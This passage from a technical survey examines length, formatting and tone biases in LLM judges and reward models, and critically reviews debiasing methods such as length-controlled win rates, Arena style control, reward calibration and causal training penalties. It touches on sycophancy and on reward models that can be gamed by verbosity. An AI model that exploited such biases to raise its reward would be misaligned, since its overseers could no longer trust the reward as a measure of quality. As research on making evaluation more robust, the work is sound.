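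Dubois and colleagues describe length as an "undesirable mediator" between the model and the judge's preference. They want to keep the model's direct effect, which they take to measure quality, and remove the part that passes through length. This use of "direct" is almost the opposite of its use in the definition of bias, where the direct effect of length is the part to remove. Their approach assumes a model deserves no credit for anything it gains by writing more.

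Hu and colleagues also calculated length-controlled win rates for GPT-4's altered answers, and comparing these with their human win rates tests this assumption.

| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate against normal answers | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81% | 35.16% | 29.56% |
| Detailed | 61.61% | 54.13% | 56.02% |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.70% | 49.37% | 58.88% |

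In all three cases, the unadjusted judge's win rates against normal answers were within about 5 points of the human win rates. The adjusted figures were off by 24, 7 and 17 points, so the adjustment made the judge agree less with people about the answers as written.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the adjustment is meant to predict the result at equal length. Compared with the last column, it is off by only 6 points for concise answers and 2 for detailed ones. The regression works fairly well for these answers, and most of the disagreement with people comes from estimating the result at equal length. For the quality-enhanced answers, the adjusted rate is 9.5 points too low even by the equal-length standard. People preferred these answers two thirds of the time, but by length-controlled win rate they are no better than the baseline.

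*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate how length affects its win rate, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If every answer is longer than the baseline's, the prediction at equal length is an extrapolation. In one of the paper's experiments, a model's answers averaged 1,883 characters longer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's, and the paper warns that the model's length-controlled score may be inaccurate.

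Dubois and colleagues showed how badly this can go wrong by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The truncated answers were both terrible and short, so the regression attributed their losses to length. The real win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty that discourages large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. When the poor answers are also the short ones, the regression can't separate the two explanations, and the strength of the penalty largely determines how much of the loss is attributed to length.

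### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In August 2024 its operators added style to the regression, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ · Z)

Each β is a model's strength after the style term accounts for the effect of style, and the ranking uses these values. Z contains the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values and then normalised, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

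Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, a normalised length difference of one unit gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

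A second regression, which left out length, shows why these coefficients are hard to interpret. The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 on the same votes. Answers with more list items tend to be longer, so the list coefficient absorbed part of the effect of length. No version of the regression includes quality, so if longer answers tend to be better, the length coefficient absorbs part of the effect of quality in the same way. The adjusted ranking then underrates models whose longer answers were better. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. It described the analysis as observational and proposed randomised trials as a next step.

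Arena's later *Sentiment Control* also adjusts for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorts into five categories from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them. A good answer to "Roast me" has to be harsh, so adjusting for tone removes part of what the user asked for.

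Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* says that the site chose Bradley-Terry partly because features such as style control are easy to add to it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. A coefficient estimated on one kind of prompt can therefore be wrong for another.

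In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias.

Adjusting for screen position is much safer than adjusting for length. Moving an answer from left to right doesn't change its text, so k = 0 and the whole effect of position is bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The value of k is uncertain for length and formatting, but it is zero for loading time if quality means the quality of the text. The company feature is harder to classify because a reply from the same company's model might fit the conversation better, and a user could reasonably value that.

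### Subtracting the average reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied a similar idea to reward models. They assume that a reward is the sum of a calibrated reward, which is what they want to recover, and a bias that depends only on length. They first estimate r̂(L), the average reward of answers of length L. They then subtract the expected difference between two answers from the actual one:

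adjusted difference = (R₁ − R₂) − (r̂(L₁) − r̂(L₂))

They estimate r̂(L) with locally weighted regression. For each length L, the procedure fits a straight line to the rewards of the answers closest in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at L. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose rewards lie far from the curve. The curve can bend, so it can fit a reward that rises a lot over the first 500 characters and not at all after 2,000.

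The method needs enough answers at each length and a bias that changes smoothly with length. Its most important assumption is that the expected difference in calibrated reward between any two lengths is zero, so answers of 40 and 400 words must be equally good on average. This is close to the unconditional independence condition of Veitch and colleagues, which even a perfect reward model violates when longer answers are better.

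The assumption is false in the six-answer dataset from the first section. Answers with a worked example scored 2.5 points higher on average, so the method would subtract 2.5 points from each of them. The table compares this with two other amounts.

| Subtracted for a worked example | Adjusted reward | Effect of adding an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the bias | A + C, which is Q | +1 |
| 1.5, the total effect | C | 0 |
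| 2.5, the observed gap | C − A | −1 |

Holding the attribute fixed is supposed to subtract 1.5. The regression subtracts more than that, because the answers with examples also happened to have a higher C. The adjusted model penalises worked examples, although they make answers better. It gives answers 1 and 4 the same reward of 1, although their qualities are 3 and 1.

The method often helped on real benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues combined the regression with a fixed penalty of one point per 1,000 characters, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, though four got slightly worse. Because RewardBench labels which answer in each pair is better, the gain suggests that many of these models overvalued length on those pairs. A version that adjusted for Markdown features instead of length gained 1.86 points.

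Their other main result is weaker evidence. The average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.293 to 0.023 with the regression alone. But subtracting the average reward at each length removes most of this correlation whatever its cause, even in a perfect reward model. They also found that the adjustment reversed few preferences in models whose rewards were only weakly correlated with length, and concluded that it has little effect on unbiased models. That follows only if the correlation measures bias, but an unbiased model could have a strong correlation because the longer answers in the dataset were better, and the method would then change it a lot.

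Pooling answers to different prompts can also create a false length effect, because rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale. For example, a reward model might score every answer to a how-to question 2 points higher than every answer to a trivia question. Since how-to answers are usually longer, the curve r̂(L) would rise with length even if length had no effect on the reward for any prompt, and the adjustment would wrongly penalise long answers.

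### Setting neurons to their medians

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score. They look for neurons whose activity is correlated with any of five features: length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt. They treat the activity of these neurons, m, as a mediator between the text x and the reward. An ordinary comparison of two answers gives the total effect:

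r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

They replace each selected neuron's activity with its median over 500 RewardBench examples, m*, and call the result a controlled direct effect:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

In one example, the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. A long, formatted answer attributes the change to a made-up "autumn hormone", and a short one gives the correct explanation. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one. After the intervention, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.0625 compared with −3.1250 for the false one.

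Setting neurons to their median controls their activity, rather than the style or quality of the text. A neuron that responds to the number of facts in an answer would also be correlated with length, and setting it to its median would remove useful information. Fein and colleagues found their length direction by comparing verbose and concise versions of the same solutions, which at least keeps the problem and final answer the same. Shinoda and colleagues use correlations across different answers, so anything that tends to accompany length can influence which neurons they select. The neurons they leave unchanged may also still carry information about length.

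They chose how many neurons to edit by measuring accuracy on the same 500 examples. This gives some protection against removing too much, since an edit that damages accuracy is unlikely to be selected. They edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and only 0.085% in the larger FsfairX. Most of the neurons correlated with the five features were in the early layers, which suggests to them that reward models detect these features through shallow processing.

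### How length regression reversed a preference

Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare their method with the fixed length penalty and with locally weighted regression. In RM-Bench, the correct answer is the more elaborate one in Easy comparisons and the plainer one in Hard comparisons.

| Reward model and adjustment | Easy | Hard | Easy minus Hard (points) | Average of Easy, Normal and Hard |
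|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.68% | 45.68% | 41.0 | 67.95% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.00% | 51.25% | 32.8 | 68.94% |
| GRM, length regression | 69.52% | 66.96% | 2.6 | 68.89% |
| GRM, neurons at medians | 86.18% | 47.59% | 38.6 | 68.55% |
| FsfairX | 88.43% | 49.82% | 38.6 | 71.33% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.39% | 59.55% | 22.8 | 73.02% |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.64% | 80.07% | −20.4 | 71.28% |
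| FsfairX, neurons at medians | 88.95% | 49.04% | 39.9 | 71.24% |

Length regression raised FsfairX's Hard score by 30 points but lowered its Easy score by almost 29, and the average hardly changed. FsfairX scored 39 points higher on Easy than on Hard before the adjustment and 20 points lower afterward, so the adjustment replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. This is over-correction, as in the last row of the worked-example table, where the amount subtracted was larger than the attribute's total effect. A high Hard score is therefore poor evidence that an adjustment has removed a bias, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would do very well on Hard comparisons and badly on Easy ones.

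For GRM, the same regression brought the two scores within 3 points of each other. That is roughly what holding length fixed should achieve, but it may still overcorrect if the longer answers deserved some credit for the information they contained. The fixed penalty, which removed only part of the preference for style, gave the best average for both models.

Over-correction also depends on the dataset. On RewardBench, length regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.68% to 90.08%. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on pairs where the better answer was longer and rose by 8 points on pairs where it was shorter. Someone who tested the method only on RewardBench would have had good reason to recommend it.

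Setting neurons to their medians avoided this problem, largely because it changed very little. GRM's Hard score rose by 1.9 points and its Easy score fell by 0.5. FsfairX's scores both moved slightly in the wrong direction, widening the gap between Easy and Hard from 38.6 points to 39.9. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that they may have edited too few of FsfairX's neurons.

They also used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and trained language models to prefer the best ones. FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs without an adjustment, in 41.7% with length regression and in 63.4% with its neurons at their medians. These are AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on FsfairX's choices:

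| Adjustment to FsfairX | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,368 | 37.78% | 49.74% |
| Length penalty | 1,881 | 44.03% | 46.88% |
| Length regression | 1,929 | 43.11% | 47.07% |
| Neurons at medians | 2,345 | 39.49% | 51.19% |

Across both reward models and two language models, the length penalty and the regression raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight cases and lowered the ordinary win rate in seven. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the lower ordinary rates to "excessive suppression" of length. That is plausible, but the judge was a GPT-4 model that may itself overvalue length, in which case part of the decline is the loss of an undeserved advantage. The length-controlled rate can't separate these explanations, because it excludes whatever an answer gains by being longer. Huang and colleagues relied on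 that rate for their main training result, a gain of about 9.5 points for Llama 3 and 7 for Gemma 2, so their measure of success rested on the same assumption as their adjustment.

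## Training experiments that remove an attribute's influence

Developers can also change how they train a reward model so that it doesn't learn to use the attribute. To test such a method, researchers need a case in which they already know how much the attribute contributes to true quality. Some create one by planting a bias in the training data. They attach a phrase mostly to the preferred answers, use the method to train a reward model on the altered data, and check whether the phrase still affects its rewards.

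### Penalties for unequal rewards

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues planted a phrase of this kind in the training data. In each prompt, a user asks a question, suggests the answer and adds "but I'm really not sure." They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained reward models with and without a penalty on the phrase's influence, and used each to train the language model Llama-3 8B by reinforcement learning.

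The penalised loss is

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)) + λ · MMD

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, in this case the rewards of answers with and without the phrase. It is zero only when the whole distributions match, not just their averages. The weight λ sets how heavily a mismatch is penalized. For an attribute such as length, the researchers sort the answers into bins and add up the MMDs between every pair of bins. Their unconditional penalty compares all the answers at once, and their conditional penalty makes the comparison separately among chosen answers and among rejected answers.

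After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the outright penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

The conditional penalty probably did so much better because the experimenters placed the phrase according to the label. A perfect reward model would give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, regardless of the phrase. Since 80% of the answers with the phrase are correct, their average reward would be 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the rest. The outright version would penalise this gap even though the phrase has no effect on the reward. The conditional penalty would be zero, because answers with and without the phrase both average 1 among the chosen answers and 0 among the rejected ones. For real preference data, the theory of Veitch and colleagues usually favours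 the outright version, so the 19.78% is weak evidence about which penalty a developer should use.

Counting only prompts where all 50 answers contain the phrase can also exaggerate the improvement. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing it, 92.67% of prompts would correspond to 99.8% of answers, and 19.78% of prompts to 96.8% of answers. If each prompt instead produced the phrase always or never, the shares of answers and prompts would be equal. The actual improvement could be anywhere between these cases. The language model had also learned the phrase before reinforcement learning, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the chosen answers. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the phrase would not have trained the language model to stop using it. Scoring the same answers with and without the phrase would have measured the bias more directly.

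The phrase may have some value. The user always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is true, and someone who isn't sure might like to hear it. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that "true" causality means "the user's belief about what is true", where "user" apparently means whoever applies the method. In this experiment, they decided that the phrase had no value. They also never tested agreement with a user who was wrong, which is the main worry about sycophancy.

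Wang and colleagues' experiments with reviews have a better standard of quality, because each review is labelled positive or negative. They filtered reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular concept, such as food. They trained reward models to prefer the correct label, trained language models on the rewards, and measured how far the concept pushed the predictions towards positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the direction of the bias. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept.

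| Reward model | Yelp bias | Yelp accuracy | IMDB bias | IMDB accuracy | Amazon bias | Amazon accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.9 | 70.1% | 18.2 | 73.9% | 9.9 | 67.0% |
| Outright penalty | 3.8 | 97.7% | 11.7 | 88.0% | 2.3 | 65.3% |
| Conditional penalty | 0.6 | 98.6% | 6.2 | 57.6% | 1.8 | 82.4% |

On IMDB, the model trained with the conditional penalty had the lowest bias of the three models but also the lowest accuracy, 16 points below the ordinary model. A classifier that guessed at random would have no bias, so low bias means little when accuracy is close to 50%.

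There was no such label for length. Wang and colleagues ranked 50 sampled answers per prompt and found that stronger penalties moved shorter answers towards the top. They take this as a sign of less length bias, but a reward model that had begun to underrate long answers would produce the same pattern.

### Pairs in which quality changes on purpose

A penalty works only on an attribute that somebody has named. Researchers can avoid this limitation by adding training pairs in which quality differs for a known reason, or doesn't differ at all. RRM, a method from 2024, makes such pairs by reusing answers across prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one taken from a different prompt, however long or well formatted the other answer is, and two answers from other prompts are labelled a tie. These labels need no judge, since a guide to changing tyres is plainly a bad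 reply to a question about grief. But they contain no information about which of two relevant answers is better.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents CROME, which adds new pairs of answers to the reward model's training data. The researchers had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash list the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. Gemini then rewrote answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time, and the reward model was trained to prefer the better version. The researchers also made neutral pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. They kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence.

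For a tied pair whose rewards differ by Δ, the loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest when Δ is zero. (The paper's combined formula has an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would push tied answers apart. The researchers clearly intended the opposite.)

These ties don't guarantee that a bias disappears on relevant answers. Suppose a reward model gives Q + 0.5A when an answer addresses the question, and 0 when it doesn't. It scores every pair of irrelevant answers as a tie but still adds 0.5A to the reward for relevant ones. The researchers also tried neutral pairs that come closer to holding quality fixed, by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one, keeping its original style, and labelling the two a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings survive changes such as paraphrasing and added irrelevant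 text. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

The theoretical argument for CROME assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that the true reward depends on only a few of the causal attributes and their combinations, and that each rewrite changes exactly one of them. The error in the learned weights then depends mainly on the number of causal attributes, and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. The argument also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, but the paper gives an example in which length changes with clarity. If every clearer rewrite is also 50 words longer, the preferred response in each pair is both clearer and longer, so the reward model cannot learn from these pairs which attribute determined the label.

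The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Training | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

CROME's advantage over RRM comes almost entirely from safety, and it does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. Its lead grew to 5.3 points for models that compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Even for those models, accuracy was about 20% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so CROME removed little of the sensitivity to changes that preserve meaning.

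Gemini chose the attributes that counted as quality in this experiment. The higher RewardBench scores show that its list of attributes and its rewrites agree with that benchmark's labels, especially on when to refuse a request. When the researchers used a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, for the same tasks, the lead over RRM fell to 2.6 points. The drop may be because Gemma chose different attributes or rewrote the answers less skilfully, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

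### The same content at different lengths

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built their pairs around one attribute, length. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. The first changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, for instance by cutting filler and repeated sentences until it was as long as the other answer in the pair. The second changed an answer's content but kept its length, for instance by replacing correct information.

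They used the first set of rewrites to look for bias in a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. Suppose the model scores a long answer 3 and a shorter rival 2.5, but scores the long answer only 2 after a rewrite cuts it to the rival's length. The rewrite has flipped the model's preference. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of its rewrites cause a flip. By this test, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were length-biased.

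For those pairs, Kim and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer the rival to the shortened answer. They also trained them to prefer original answers to damaged versions of the same length. The first kind of label comes from the old reward model, because they had set aside the dataset's own preferences. These labels are good if length is the only thing distorting that model's scores, and Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that any preference remaining at equal length reflects content. But answers of equal length can differ in formatting or tone, which a reward model can also overvalue.

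A rewrite can also keep the meaning but lose quality. The definition of fixed content allows changes in redundancy and structure, but a beginner may need a point explained twice. If shortening an answer made it less useful, the fall from 3 to 2 in the example could be justified, and the flip wouldn't show a length bias.

Kim and colleagues tested the new reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original model chose the shorter answer in 24.9% of them and the retrained one in 49.3%. Kim and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, and it does show that the retrained model favours length less strongly. But choosing at random would score 50%, and always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%. Average accuracy on RewardBench moved from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is also consistent with guessing. These scores are almost no evidence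 that the retrained model had learned to judge content.

The language models trained on the rewards provide better evidence. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the opponent, using the retrained reward model raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. It also raised the ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, even though the answers were about half as long, whereas the length adjustments in the previous section usually lowered the ordinary rate. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because Kim and colleagues also tested ODIN, an earlier method that gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality. The language model trained with ODIN gave equally short answers, but its win rate was 11.3%. ODIN averaged 49.6% on RewardBench, so the benchmark results didn't predict this difference.

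### Dividing the model's representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to work without a named attribute or rewritten answers. The reward model compresses its internal representation of a prompt and answer into two lists of numbers. The first has 128 numbers and is meant to contain what matters for the reward. Only this list determines the score. The second has 512 numbers and is meant to contain everything else.

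The loss has three further terms. The first is a penalty that limits how much information each list can carry. The second is a reconstruction term that requires the two lists together to still describe the answer. The third uses a small adversarial model to predict the preference label from the second list, and training adjusts the lists so that these predictions fail.

Yang and colleagues tested this by planting their own phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data they added it to 30% of each, so that it no longer predicted the label. This phrase is a more convincing example of a worthless attribute than "Yes, you are right."

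| Reward model | Accuracy without planting | Accuracy after training on the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Distribution penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | Not given | 67.1% |
| Factored | 72.3% | 70.6% |

If the researchers added the phrase to each test answer independently, 42% of the pairs have it in exactly one answer. A model that always picked that answer, and was right on 70.6% of the other pairs, would be about 62% accurate overall. The ordinary reward model did slightly worse, so it seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely. The factored model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, even though no one specified which phrase to ignore.

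It is less clear why the method worked. During training the phrase predicts the label, just as real merit does. The adversary therefore removes the phrase from the second list, and the reconstruction term favors storing it in the first, where it can affect the score. The researchers prove that a method like theirs can find the right division, but the proof assumes several environments in which the spurious features vary while the causes of the reward stay the same. The experiments use ordinary preference datasets, with no separate environments. Limiting the information in the lists may have mattered most. Without either limit, accuracy on the planted test fell to 46.0%, compared with 67.3% without the adversary.

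In Yang and colleagues' mathematical tests, the other reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions, the opposite of the usual length bias. Several newer models did the same in Fein and colleagues' experiment. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for the factored model and 0.09 for a model trained with the distribution penalty on length. All of these solutions were correct, but the longer ones probably answered harder problems, so some of the variation may not be due to length.

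A model that responded to nothing would also produce a flat line, so the researchers tested whether the factored model still responded to correctness by editing only the final answers of solutions. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one lowered the factored model's reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. Correcting a wrong answer raised its reward in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary model.

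This method uses preference labels to define quality, so it is unlikely to remove a bias that all the annotators share. This hardly matters for mathematics, because the labels record which solution was correct. When the researchers trained language models on the rewards, final-answer accuracy on two benchmarks averaged 74.0% with the factored reward model and 67.8% with the ordinary one. That result is easy to trust because the answers can be checked against a key. For everyday dialogue, the researchers used other language models to compare the trained ones, and these judges may share the annotators' preferences.

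### Equal treatment only where a detail shouldn't matter

An attribute can also be irrelevant to quality on some prompts and essential on others. Wang and colleagues applied their penalties to conversations that mentioned people's age, gender or race, which they sorted into 60 groups. A measure of discrimination in the resulting language models' decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the outright one. But the penalties push all groups towards the same distribution of rewards, even on medical questions where a patient's age or sex should change the advice.

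Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, decided prompt by prompt. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. Under a policy that they had developed with domain experts, GPT-5.6 Sol put each pair into one of three classes:

| Class | Pairs | What the answers should do | Example |
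|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same content in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the detail | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either | Advice before a blind date |

The invariant pairs allow an unusually clean measurement of bias, because an answer that mentions neither race nor gender should be equally good for both prompts. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under each prompt with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The average reward was 0.243 higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. If the labels are right, these differences are direct effects with quality held fixed.

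Most of that difference can't influence training with GRPO, the method they used, because GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus for every answer to the white prompt cancels out. But answers that the language model had written for the white prompt gained 0.331 from being scored under it, while answers written for the black prompt gained only 0.153. Half the gap between those gains, about 0.09, is a bonus for answers that suit the group in the prompt. The equivalent bonus for gender is about 0.15. These bonuses don't cancel out, and they encourage a language model to answer the two groups differently.

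Demir and colleagues left the reward model as it was and changed how they trained the language model, a small one based on Qwen3-4B. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the answers to them, and τ a rule that swaps words such as "she" and "he". Their most successful method adds a penalty on

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

The first term compares the average rewards of two sets of answers under the woman's prompt: those written for a woman, and those written for a man but reworded to refer to a woman. The second does the same with the genders swapped. Scoring both sets under one prompt removes any bonus that comes from the prompt. The penalty equalises average rewards, so two sets of answers could satisfy it and still give different advice.

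The main experiment used only invariant pairs for training. Three language models judged whether the answers were equal in substance, tone and assumptions about ability, and whether they avoided uninvited remarks about race or gender. Ordinary training lowered all four scores, and the matching penalty kept them higher. Existing benchmarks were unreliable. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the ordinary model looked less biased than before training. All the methods also reached similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no person, so those rewards did not reveal the difference.

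They then trained on all the data except the agnostic pairs, and applied the penalty only to the invariant ones.

| Test | Ordinary training | With the matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant pairs, judges' scores | Lower | Higher |
| Questions that call for equal treatment | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | Gap between groups grows | Gap grows to the same level |
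| Dependent pairs, judges' scores | Fall | Stay near the starting level |
| Questions that call for different treatment | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays lower |

The judges' scores suggest that the language model learned to treat people equally on invariant pairs without ignoring relevant details on dependent ones. However, on the questions in the last row, which come from an outside benchmark called Difference Awareness, the penalty appears to have made the model less willing to distinguish between groups even when it should. The judges' scores are also noisy. All three judges gave the same score on 81.0% of ratings for invariant pairs, but their agreement was only 0.26 by a measure that corrects for chance.

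The judges' instructions use the same view of fairness as the labels, so high scores show that the training achieved the labelling policy's aims, but not that the policy is right. In one pair, a white person and a black person each ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. One of the trained models gave both users much of the same advice, but also gave the black user the names of Black-led organisations that offer financial workshops. The judges marked the pair down, though some users who mention their race may want exactly that information. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that such labels rest on "contestable normative claims", and they plan to release the prompt pairs without the judging instructions to avoid presenting their own decisions as ground truth.
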